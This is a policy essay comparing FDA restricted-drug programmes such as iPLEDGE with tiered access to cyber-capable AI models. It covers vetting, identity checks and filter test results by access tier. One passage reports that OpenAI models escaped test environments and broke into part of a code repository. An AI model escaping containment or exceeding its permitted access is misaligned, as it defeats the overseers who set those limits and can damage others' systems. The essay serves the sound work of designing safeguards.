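# Prescriber certification and restricted drug distribution as models for tiered access to AI

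## How access to risky drugs and to powerful AI models is restricted

A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) is a safety programme that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require for a drug whose benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. In its strictest form, it limits who may prescribe, dispense and receive the drug, and requires a check, such as a negative pregnancy test, before each supply. Developers of artificial intelligence have adopted a similar approach called tiered access, in which users get different models, or the same model with different safeguards, depending on how much vetting they have passed. For example, a security firm that has proved its identity and stated its purpose may get help with software flaws that the developer withholds from the general public.

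Drug restriction and tiered access to AI developed separately. Drug restriction has a statute and a regulator behind it and, in the case of the acne drug isotretinoin, more than twenty years of operation. Tiered access is a few years old and rests largely on companies' own terms. The record of drug restriction is a reasonable guide to the burdens tiered access will impose and the people it will fail to keep out, provided that mechanisms built for drugs also work for software. They may not, because software can be copied at almost no cost, a general-purpose model has no single approved use, and no doctor or pharmacist stands between the seller and the user.

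### The ladder of drug access

American law sorts medicines by how much supervision their use needs. Anyone can buy an over-the-counter drug such as ibuprofen, guided only by the label. Under section 503(b) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug requires a prescription when its toxicity, method of use or necessary precautions make it unsafe to use without a licensed practitioner's supervision. A single medical licence lets a doctor prescribe most drugs on the market, either for their indication (the use for which FDA approved them) or off-label, for something else. Product-liability law also relies on the doctor, since under the learned-intermediary doctrine a manufacturer usually meets its duty to warn by warning the prescriber.

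This middle tier operates on a large scale. *REMS Logic Model* (Toyserkani, Robottom and Morrato, 2025) reports that more than 163 million Americans had used at least one prescription medicine in the past 30 days, and that a billion prescriptions are written each year. A control at that scale has to add very little work to each prescription, and this one does, because ordinarily neither the doctor nor the pharmacist has to ask the manufacturer's permission.

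A risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) need not be strict. Some programmes consist of a patient leaflet or letters to doctors, with a timetable for assessing whether the programme works. The restrictive provisions are called elements to assure safe use. The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* section allows FDA to require them only for a drug that has been shown to be effective, but whose risk is so serious that FDA would otherwise refuse or withdraw approval. If the drug first came to market without these elements, FDA must also find that the lighter measures are not enough.

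Without the restrictions, these drugs could not legally be sold at all. Doctors who resent the paperwork tend to compare it with an ordinary prescription, which is not an option for these drugs. Congress framed the provision as a way to make dangerous drugs available, and the provision's heading refers to drugs "that would otherwise be unavailable". Anyone who borrows this approach for AI needs to ask whether the developer would really have withheld the model without the restriction.

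Section 505-1(f)(3) of the Act, which is the same provision under its other number, gives FDA six elements to choose from:

- (A) Prescribers have particular training or experience, or hold a special certification.
- (B) Pharmacies, practitioners or care settings that dispense the drug hold a special certification.
- (C) Patients receive the drug only in certain care settings, such as hospitals.
- (D) Patients receive the drug only with evidence of safe-use conditions, such as a laboratory result.
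- (E) Each patient undergoes certain monitoring.
- (F) Each patient joins a registry.

FDA can combine these elements to suit the risk. For example, the multiple sclerosis drug Lemtrada is given only in hospitals and infusion centres because the infusion can cause a life-threatening reaction (FDA, *Roles of Different Participants in REMS*). *Putting the Pieces Together*, by two FDA officials (Robottom and Sammarco, 2024), sorts the elements by their intended effect. Training and certification are meant to affect knowledge, while care-setting rules, documented test results and monitoring are meant to affect behaviour, and a registry collects information about the risk. Prescriber certification is therefore mainly a way to educate prescribers, and programmes that require it almost always require training too (FDA, *Background Materials for REMS Standardization and Evaluation Public Meeting*).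 Medical licensing has already determined whether the prescriber is fit to handle dangerous drugs.

The statute also limits the restrictions. Elements must be commensurate with the specific serious risk on the drug's label and, considering that risk, must "not be unduly burdensome on patient access to the drug". FDA must give particular consideration to patients who have life-threatening conditions, functional limitations or trouble reaching care, for instance in rural areas. Within 30 days of imposing an element, it must publish an explanation of how the element will reduce the risk. As far as practicable, the elements should match those for similar drugs and fit existing distribution systems. The company must assess the programme at 18 months, at three years and in the seventh year, and FDA can order changes at any time to reduce the burden. A manufacturer may not use the elements to block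 or delay a generic competitor.

In November 2026, FDA told the makers of thalidomide, lenalidomide and pomalidomide, cancer drugs that can cause severe birth defects, to simplify their programmes. OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) reports that the changes will let some patients test for pregnancy at home and end certain patient surveys. Patients will still be tested as often as before, and pharmacies still can't dispense the drugs without a confirmed negative result. The old rules apply until FDA approves the companies' proposed changes, for which it set no deadline.

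Few drugs are restricted at this level. *FDA officials discuss REMS transparency efforts* (2024), from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), gave 67 active programmes out of 312 in all, and the 67 included light programmes as well as strict ones. Nearly four in five programmes had already ended, so most drug restrictions of this kind have been temporary. In June 2025 FDA dropped the requirement for a group of engineered-cell cancer treatments (CAR-T therapies), as *Gastrointestinal toxicity of targeted cancer therapies in the United States* records, and in August 2026 it approved a new myeloma drug, iberdomide, with a restricted programme of its own. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Public Dashboard* gives running totals, including those for the safe-use elements. The agency updates the dashboard weekly and warns against using it for trend analysis.

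### One supply of isotretinoin

One example is isotretinoin, which treats severe acne and causes severe birth defects. Since 2005, American patients have been able to get it only through a restricted programme called iPLEDGE, which the FDA approved as a REMS in 2010. The programme's guide, iPLEDGE REMS, describes a computer system with "verifiable, traceable links between prescriber, patient, pharmacy, and wholesaler".

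FDA decides whether a drug needs a programme and approves the one the manufacturer proposes. The manufacturer must then run it; FDA handles no prescriptions itself. All isotretinoin manufacturers take part in iPLEDGE, so a patient cannot avoid the rules by switching to another company's capsules. Access can first be blocked at the approval stage, before any patient is involved, because the drug is not sold unless FDA and the companies agree on an acceptable programme.

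A dermatologist needs more than a medical licence to prescribe isotretinoin. FDA's *Questions and Answers on the iPLEDGE REMS* explains that prescribers must register with iPLEDGE before they can prescribe the drug, and pharmacies must register before they can dispense it. The system can therefore stop an unregistered prescriber automatically. A registered prescriber can still decide that a particular patient should not have isotretinoin, and no computer in the chain reviews that clinical judgement.

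If the dermatologist goes ahead, the patient must enrol and agree to the programme's requirements to get the drug. The dermatologist places the patient in one of two risk categories, based on whether the patient can become pregnant. Patients who can become pregnant have much stricter requirements, which apply from before treatment until 30 days after it ends.

FDA slides on iPLEDGE list monthly counselling for all patients and monthly pregnancy tests among the safe-use conditions. After its advisers met in March 2023, FDA decided that prescribers need to document counselling only at enrolment for patients who cannot become pregnant, a change set out in its *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*. For a patient who can become pregnant, a positive test prevents the drug from being dispensed, and a missing test delays it.

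The prescription now goes to a registered pharmacy, where the separate records are checked together. Before dispensing, the pharmacist must obtain a Risk Management Authorization. *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* (2023), from IPMG, the manufacturers' group that runs the programme, describes this as the last contact with the system before the patient receives the drug. A 2022 version of FDA's *Questions and Answers on the iPLEDGE REMS* told pharmacists to get an authorization for each prescription, through the programme's website or by telephone. If the system withholds it, the pharmacist cannot release the capsules, even though the dermatologist has prescribed them. FDA notes that in programmes of this type, a pharmacist who cannot verify a test may have to phone the prescriber's office. The wholesaler belongs to the same linked system, so the controls also cover the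 pharmacy's stock.

Registration happens once, but much of the rest of the process is repeated each month. Drugs that cause birth defects may come in one-month supplies, with a new negative pregnancy test required before each refill.

Two features of this chain will matter for AI. First, the prescriber, patient and pharmacist must all act before the drug is supplied, and each has their own reasons to refuse. The manufacturer, who profits from the sale, runs the system but does not examine the patient or hand over the drug. Second, once the patient has a month's capsules, the others in the chain cannot see whether she takes them, shares them or stores them, and their only remaining leverage is the next month's supply.

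### Hosted models, open weights and structured access

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training produces. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. A developer can therefore supply it in two different ways.

With hosted access, the developer keeps the file containing the model's weights. Users send requests over the internet, and the provider's computers run the model and return only the output. Each request comes through an account, so the provider can link it to a customer. The provider can also filter requests and replies automatically, log them, limit the number of requests, or close the account. If the developer instead publishes the weights, anyone can download and alter them, for example by training the model further until it no longer declines dangerous requests. The developer does not see this happen and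 cannot recall the copies.

The idea of using hosted access as a safety measure goes back to *Structured access* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane. He proposed controlled, arm's-length interaction as an alternative to publishing a model or keeping it private, the two options developers tended to consider at the time. This was meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of general circulation while people continued to use the safe ones. Under his proposal, the developer has to restrict how people use the system and prevent them from escaping those restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane favoured cloud services over software that runs on the customer's own machine because customers can remove restrictions from a file they hold.

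Tiered access is structured access with conditions that vary by user. The provider may relax its filters for customers who have passed a check, or it may offer its strongest model only to a short list of users. Anthropic took the second approach in 2026 with Mythos, a model able to find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software. In *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs*, Michael Posner, a professor of ethics and finance at New York University, writes that Anthropic put off public release and shared the model with more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI and Anthropic also run access programmes for vetted users.

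Hosted access seems to give the provider stronger control in one respect than anything in pharmacy, including the isotretinoin chain. Patients take their capsules home, but the model stays with the provider, which can refuse any request and see use as it happens. The closest medical equivalent is element (C), under which a patient may receive an infusion only under supervision. This control doesn't extend to what the model produces. Once a working attack program is on the user's screen, the provider can no more take it back than a pharmacy can a dispensed capsule, and the program can be used repeatedly.

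Restrictions on AI access are much weaker in another respect, because they lack a middle tier. Public chat products are roughly comparable to over-the-counter drugs, and restricted models to REMS drugs, but nothing corresponds to prescription drugs. There is no licensed profession whose members can obtain a capable model because they are trained, have taken an oath and could lose their livelihoods. FDA's certification requirement for isotretinoin applies to doctors whom a licensing board has already examined and can discipline. A developer vetting a customer for a cyber-capable model usually has no such licensing to rely on, so it has to do the work of both the licensing board and the certification program itself, separately for each product.

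### The counterparts set side by side

Writers have compared AI with drug regulation for several years, but mostly to discuss whether a product may go on sale. *Safe before Sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on FDA's oversight to argue for checks on large general-purpose models before they reach the market. Much of the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concerns the leverage a regulator gains when a product cannot be sold without its consent. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined approval regulation for AI in the same year. After the Mythos announcement, Posner complained that no federal agency has authority to set guardrails for such a release, and that the disclosure laws of California and New York do not let regulators pause a deployment or require mitigations. Writers have given far less attention to the conditions placed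 on each prescription of a dangerous product once it is on sale, and nobody seems to have published a mapping of the REMS elements onto AI access.

The pairings in the table are a proposal based on comparing the statute with how hosted models work. None of the works just mentioned supports them. The last column gives the assumption each pairing depends on.

| Drug mechanism | Nearest AI counterpart | What the pairing assumes |
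|---|---|---|
| (A) Prescriber training or certification | A vetted deployer: a firm or institution that accepts stated duties before it uses the model or passes it on | The deployer knows its end users and has something to lose |
| (B) Certified pharmacy | A cloud platform or reseller with permission to serve the model | Whoever serves the model can refuse a request that the developer would accept |
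| (C) Certain care settings only | Hosted access, or use inside a secured facility | The weights stay where they are, and the harm does not leave with the output |
| (D) Evidence of safe-use conditions | A use attestation, backed by proof such as a network owner's written permission for a security test | Someone can verify the statement before access begins |
| (E) Monitoring of each patient | Audit logs and automatic detection of misuse | A reviewer can tell harmful use from ordinary use |
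| (F) Patient registry | A know-your-customer check tied to an account | One account stands for one accountable person |
| Indication | A declared use | The purpose is narrow enough for a departure from it to show |
| Implementation system, such as the iPLEDGE website and call centre | The developer's own system for granting and ending access | The party that runs the system has reason to enforce it |

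The registry and the identity check are similar in form because both tie a supply to a named person, but Robottom and Sammarco class the registry as a way of learning about a risk, while a developer wants the identity check mainly to exclude people. The pharmacy pairing is the loosest of these. Much of iPLEDGE's strength comes from a pharmacist who works for neither the manufacturer nor the prescriber, whereas an AI developer that hosts its own model is manufacturer, wholesaler and pharmacy in one. The implementation system is a closer match than it looks. FDA's *REMS Logic Model* (2024) gives websites, call centres and databases of certified care settings as examples, and the company builds all of these, so in both fields the seller runs the system that restricts access. But the AI developer has no regulator that approves the design and can order it tightened or loosened, and a customer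 it turns away has no protection like the statutory rule against undue burden.

Throughout the table, the drug and AI restrictions differ in the users they must guard against. Most REMS elements presume that the patient wants the protection, so they supply knowledge and catch lapses. A patient on Lemtrada does not want an infusion reaction. A woman on isotretinoin will seldom want to injure a child she may later have, and her case is closer to AI because the injury falls on someone else. Drug law does recognise users with other aims, and the statute counts harm from abuse among the adverse events that can justify a REMS. But a restricted AI model has to withstand people who seek access in order to cause harm, and who will complete whatever training, enrolment and attestation is required. The drug record should therefore be a better guide to how tiered access works for careless users, and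 for honest users who are short of time, than to how well it stops a determined attacker.

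## Vetted deployers compared with certified prescribers

When a pharmacist sees that a doctor is certified to prescribe a restricted drug, the pharmacist learns that the doctor is an identified person, understands the drug's dangers, has accepted certain duties, and can lose the certification. An AI developer's approval of a customer may establish all four kinds of facts or only the customer's identity.

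In 2013 FDA described how drug programmes establish a doctor's identity, competence, duties and standing. For identity, the doctor fills in an enrolment form, usually giving a state licence number or similar identifier, so the manufacturer relies on checks a public body has already made. For competence, the doctor usually completes training, and may have to state or show that they can diagnose a particular side effect. Only a few programmes ended with a test, typically multiple choice, and one programme temporarily blocked doctors who failed three times. For duties, the doctor signs an agreement to follow the programme's rules, and may also consent to audits by the manufacturer. For standing, some programmes make doctors recertify regularly, and those who let their certification lapse can't prescribe the drug until they renew.

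A doctor who loses certification for isotretinoin can still prescribe penicillin, so the heavier penalty is losing the medical licence, which ends all prescribing. The comparison with AI therefore depends on how many of the licence's functions developers perform themselves.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. A request to find weak points in code may be worded identically whether it comes from the code's maintainer or from someone planning a break-in. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this ambiguity as a reason for the programme, since restrictions aimed at attackers had also obstructed honest work. OpenAI began to consider who was asking as well as what they asked. Approved users were still forbidden to steal data, create malware or test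 systems without permission. Teams that wanted a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only level.

The programme grew quickly. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Users with the highest level of approval got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant with fewer restrictions on sensitive tasks.

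By May there were three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a published flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites. Default GPT-5.5, with the safeguards that every customer gets, would not write a working exploit but offered harmless alternatives, such as a scanner for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but would not run the exploit against a live address. Users at this level also could not get help with credential theft, hiding from detection, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the third level, ran the exploit, took over the test service and read back details of its operating system. OpenAI chose these examples itself, so they show how it wants the levels to behave but are little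 evidence of how often the filters make mistakes.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the levels control how much of a model's existing skill a customer can use. In May, only defenders responsible for critical infrastructure could join the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview. OpenAI recommended the middle level to most security teams.

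In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the release came days after the company delayed its next flagship model, Astra, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI also reorganised the approved levels into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems or those of a consenting party.

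OpenAI now requires higher approval for stronger models, as its rules for Astra show. As of late November 2026, it relaxed the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and several later models for anyone with Blue approval, but relaxed those on GPT-6 Astra only for Red customers. At the end of the month, OpenAI extended the relaxed Astra to Blue users whose organisation also held Red approval, but it still required Red approval itself for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers need another approval besides Red to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI introduced in November.

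Applicants describe their organisation, its security capabilities and their planned work. OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Individuals must be adults and can apply only for Blue. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval at either level.

A doctor who meets a drug programme's requirements becomes certified, but OpenAI may reject a Daybreak applicant who completes every step. It publishes no standard of evidence that would let applicants predict the decision.

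### From Project Glasswing to Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic began with a much shorter list. It released Mythos to its first partners through Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and limited to defensive work. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) names CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Google and Nvidia among the partners, along with the companies already mentioned. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this short list with OpenAI's attempt to reach many defenders. Anthropic had judged its model too dangerous for a wide release, so it chose the customers in advance and had little need for an admission procedure.

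That contrast had faded by October. Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme that had relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports. The result, the Cyber Verification Program, includes Mythos at all three of its tiers, and the tier determines which requests Anthropic's filters block. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules as they stood in early December 2026:

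- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals and organisations can apply, organisations have no default limit on users, and Anthropic aims to decide in two days.
- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and writing exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. The target is two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower.
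- Specialized Access covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users per organisation and has no target time, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Glasswing members move into this tier.

Some acts remain off limits at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

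Anthropic applies a similar division to biology. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 For Advanced Coding* reports that Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos through a separate Life Sciences program. A drug programme can also split one product by use. For a group of anaemia drugs, the FDA once required certification only for doctors who prescribed them to cancer patients, because the risk in question arose in those patients.

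Anthropic's own test suggests that the important boundary lies between its first tier, Defense Access, and its second, Red Team Access. Its staff gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that without approval, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34.

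OpenAI's levels show a similar jump on a different set of sensitive requests, including authentication bypasses and privilege escalation. According to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent of them with standard safeguards and about 2 percent through Daybreak Blue, while the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3 percent. Both tests concentrate on work the lower tiers are not meant to allow, so they are a poor measure of how useful those tiers are for ordinary defence. But they do suggest that careful vetting matters most one level above Blue and Defense Access, where a mistaken approval releases far more.

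### Which of the four the developers check

| Component | Certified prescriber | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Enrolment, usually with a licence or provider number | Identity verification for individuals; verification and a review for organisations | Photo identification for individuals; legal name, address and registration number as well for organisations |
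| Competence | Medical licence, training on the drug and sometimes a test | Questions about the applicant's security capabilities | A description of the work for Defense Access; proof of experience for Red Team Access |
| Duties | Signed agreement to carry out the programme's safety steps | A policy against cyber abuse, and use only on systems the customer owns or has permission to test | Programme terms, security controls and, for in-house and government red teams, advance permission for each test |
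| Standing | Recertification, backed by a licence that a state board can revoke | Approval at OpenAI's discretion; individuals who miss a security requirement return to standard access | Approval that Anthropic can narrow or withdraw at its discretion |

Both companies check identity, and for individuals they do so more directly than a drug manufacturer that takes down a licence number.

Vetting for competence is patchier. Anthropic accepts several kinds of proof for Red Team Access. A penetration-testing firm can qualify for consideration with a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certifications, and a redacted report or client reference from the past year. An in-house team can offer its members' certifications,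 conference talks or a redacted test report. These are sensible signs of general professional competence, so they resemble a medical licence more than certification to prescribe a particular drug.

Neither company's published admission steps include a course or test on the model itself, whereas drug manufacturers teach prescribers about the drug. This matters because these models can act on their own for long periods. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI's 5.6 models escaped test environments during the summer and broke into part of an online code repository. An honest and skilled penetration tester could cause similar damage by giving an agent a loosely worded target. Training in how to confine the agent would be the closest equivalent to teaching a dermatologist about isotretinoin and pregnancy. It would not guarantee containment, since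 the escapes began inside OpenAI, whose staff presumably know the models best. Anthropic relies on a technical precaution for this risk, requiring Red Team customers to attest that they control outbound connections from their networks.

Prescribers and vetted customers also have different kinds of duties. A prescriber promises to do particular things for each patient, such as arranging a pregnancy test, and a pharmacist can withhold the drug until there is proof. A vetted customer mostly promises to avoid certain acts and to keep the account secure. The closest match to a prescriber's duties is Anthropic's rule that someone with authority over a system must approve each test in advance. But the applicant confirms this practice only once, when applying, and Anthropic doesn't ask to see the approval before each test begins.

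Withdrawing access looks like a weak sanction. Anthropic can end access when it sees activity that breaks its policies, but a customer it removes can still apply to OpenAI, and a rejected applicant can try Anthropic again after seven days. AI approval therefore resembles drug certification without the prescriber's licence behind it. The sanction may grow stronger as the work comes to depend on the models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models now gives companies a competitive advantage, as talent, data and infrastructure do. A testing firm that lost both suppliers might also lose clients, and it would have no licensing board to hear its side.

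AI developers also consider whether an applicant might deliberately misuse the product or pass it on, which none of the four components covers. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons an organisation might not get access, including the risk that someone would divert the capability or an authority would compel access to it, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police bodies. FDA's account of certification contains no comparable reason for refusing someone. A developer has to judge good faith from business records and declared purposes.

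### Approving an organisation and approving a person

In 2013, every drug programme that certified prescribers certified them individually. Programmes that certified dispensers approved the whole pharmacy or hospital, which named a representative to manage enrolment and usually train the staff. FDA gives no reason for the difference, but it fits the two jobs, since prescribing depends on one person's judgement about a patient, while any trained employee can follow a dispensing routine.

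AI developers vet both individuals and organisations, but they reserve the strongest tiers for organisations. An independent researcher can pass a personal identity check and get Daybreak Blue or Defense Access. To get Red or Red Team Access, the same researcher generally has to work for an approved organisation, and may never deal with the developer. At Anthropic, an administrator assigns access by role or workspace. At OpenAI, reduced refusals stay off until a workspace owner turns them on for particular users or projects. Developers may therefore have examined the users with the strongest access less than other users, even though they can do the most damage with a model.

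The arrangement makes sense because an organisation has a registration number, assets that a court can reach and a reputation among clients. It can also supervise its staff daily, which a developer can't. Anthropic makes applicants for the upper two tiers attest to background checks and to the use of devices that the organisation controls. If a company relies on outside testers, the testing firm must apply in its own right, so the company's approval doesn't cover its contractors. User limits also help, since an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within it.

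But one approval can still cover 75 people based on evidence about a few of them. A small firm needs only two certified testers, and the published rules don't require the other users to be certified. A hospital pharmacy works in a similar way, except that the pharmacist fills a prescription that a separately certified doctor has written. In an approved red team, the same unexamined employee may choose the target, write the instructions and receive the result. To follow the drug model more closely, developers could keep approving organisations but also require each holder of a Red Team seat to be named and individually qualified.

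Organisation-wide approval is loosest at the lower tier. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user automatically, whether or not they do security work. This is easier to justify because Defense Access unlocked so little of the attack work in the tests above.

### Deciding for someone else

A prescriber decides whether another person should have a drug. The doctor gains little from prescribing it to an unsuitable patient, and the patient can't override a refusal. A vetted AI user usually decides for himself. Once OpenAI has approved a security researcher, no one in the doctor's role considers whether each request is wise. The researcher is more like a doctor who prescribes for himself, and the developer's filters are the only other check on his requests.

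The comparison with prescribers fits better when a security firm works for clients. Anthropic treats this as external use, which requires separate approval for each service, and distinguishes three arrangements. In one, a managed service, the firm's own staff run the model, review the results and give the client a finished product, such as a list of flaws. The client never instructs the model or sees its raw output. This arrangement is the closest in either company's rules to that of doctor and patient, because a professional uses a powerful product on the client's behalf and can decline to do so.

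Clients of a constrained product use something the firm has built on the model, but they can't direct the model or see its output. Any other product is unconstrained, including a service whose customers type their own instructions. A firm that sells either kind is no longer acting as a prescriber. Its position resembles a pharmacy's, because it supplies many people the developer has never met and makes no judgement about individual requests.

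Anthropic opened these routes in stages, starting with the one that kept customers furthest from the model. In October it took applications only for managed services. By December it also took them for constrained products at the Defense tier, with data retention switched on, but not for unconstrained products. OpenAI bars Daybreak customers from reselling access or building it into products for outsiders, and directs firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that the programme lets approved companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own services.

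A certified pharmacy makes its checks each time it supplies a drug, but Anthropic asks a firm with a constrained product only once what the product does, who uses it and how they interact with it. A company officer must sign the application. These questions test the product's design, which would be adequate where customers can only press a button and receive a patch. With an unconstrained product, any customer could ask for an attack, so the firm would need to vet its customers. Anthropic has good reason to keep excluding such products until it can say what that vetting involves.

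### Tiers run by public bodies

So far the companies that sell the models also decide who may have them. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that public bodies decide instead. Their first tier, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. The second, for research and development, adds registration, identity checks and monitoring as capability rises. The third covers models at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations could use these, for vetted purposes, and the weights would stay private.

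An evaluator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on four scales:

- capability, judged from training compute, benchmarks and tests for dangerous skills;
- autonomy, from answering single prompts up to acquiring resources or creating further agents;
- the consequences of failure in the system's field;
- declared use and demonstrated safety.

The highest rating decides the tier, so T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S). A developer could not move a powerful agent into the first tier by describing it as a teaching aid. A second rule caps the breadth of access, X, which runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone). The cap falls as capability, autonomy or consequences increase, and rises with demonstrated safety. In one version, the regulator widens access until the expected risk reaches a limit it has set. Toh and Jain don't estimate the risk or the limit, so the formula shows the direction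 in which access should change but doesn't set actual thresholds.

They consider letting developers assign tiers themselves or having legislators fix thresholds, but prefer independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, which would not lose sales by restricting a model. A standards body would publish common criteria across borders, and common tiers would prevent one developer from offering to everyone what a rival had restricted. Developers' own safety policies offer little assurance that they would assign tiers impartially. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' published policies against 65 criteria and found a median of 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The study covers written commitments on catastrophic risk and doesn't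 measure how well anyone vets customers, but those policies guide the decision to restrict a model.

The proposal is much less developed on who should get access. It covers the equivalent of the FDA's decision about which drugs need restrictions, but largely omits the equivalent of a licensing board's decision about who may prescribe them. None of its variables describes the applicant. X measures how many people have access and on what terms, so it has the same value for a hundred experienced testers as for a hundred beginners on the same terms. Access to the third tier depends on legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse, but Toh and Jain don't say what evidence would establish the first two, how long an approval would last or how a rejected applicant could appeal. Anthropic's list of accreditations and test reports is considerably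 more specific.

Their rule for combining ratings also fits poorly with hosted models. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, whose capability would presumably put it in the third tier, and good safety results can't lower a rating based on capability. Read strictly, the rule would end public access to Fable, even with its filters. A regulator could avoid this by rating each filtered version as a separate system, but it would then have to judge how well the filters hold up, which is harder than rating the model once.

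Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish weights regardless. A public body could ease the first problem by issuing approvals that belong to the tester and that every developer accepts, though Toh and Jain don't propose this. A penetration tester would then qualify once, as a doctor does, and would have more to lose than an account with one company.

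## Identity checks compared with patient registries

A registry for a restricted drug can enforce conditions before each supply, such as having this month's test result on record. It can link a patient's records across pharmacies, so that a patient refused by one gains nothing by going to another. It can also track what happens to the people who take the drug. The isotretinoin programme, iPLEDGE, does all three. It enforces its conditions through monthly authorization, its database covers every manufacturer's capsules, and prescribers must report pregnancies so that the programme can look for their causes.

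The nearest counterpart to a patient registry in AI is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which developers borrowed from banking. It establishes whether an account belongs to a real, identifiable person or business. A registry needs that information too, because nobody can link a customer's records if the name keeps changing. But verifying a name doesn't show whether a particular use is safe, what the customer did with the model, or what other companies have recorded about the customer. After checking identity, banks must also monitor transactions and report suspicious ones.

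### What AI developers verify

OpenAI began asking some developers for identity documents in April 2025 through a process called Verified Organization. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes it as a way to unlock advanced models with a government-issued ID. According to the Bulgarian outlet Banker, each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it introduced the process because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies.

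The process has since become more thorough. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks, and a product may require either or both. For a business, OpenAI may compare the legal name, address and registration number with official records and screen for risk. For a person, it requires an original, physical government ID and sometimes a selfie, and it rejects scans, student cards and mobile driving licences. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and someone who tries to verify several may lose access. This limit provides a little of the linking that a registry does, because it makes it harder for one person to collect approved accounts, but it covers only accounts with OpenAI.

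Individuals who want relaxed safeguards for security work must meet more requirements. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and signals such as "device health", all handled through Persona, an identity-verification company. Members must also protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a physical device that holds a sign-in credential. In *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), OpenAI first told individual members who used its most permissive models to turn on a stricter sign-in setting by 1 June. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it then required hardware keys for all individual members from 1 September, though it later gave existing members until 1 October.

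The ID check and the hardware key address different threats. The ID check connects a person to an account at enrolment, while the key protects the account afterwards, mainly against thieves who have obtained a password. OpenAI requires a passkey that the owner can't copy off the device, and doesn't accept one stored on a phone or in a password manager. It also checks the model of the key during registration. A physical key is harder to share widely than a password, so it supports the assumption that one account stands for one accountable person. It doesn't stop a member who was dishonest from the start, or who signs in and lets someone else type.

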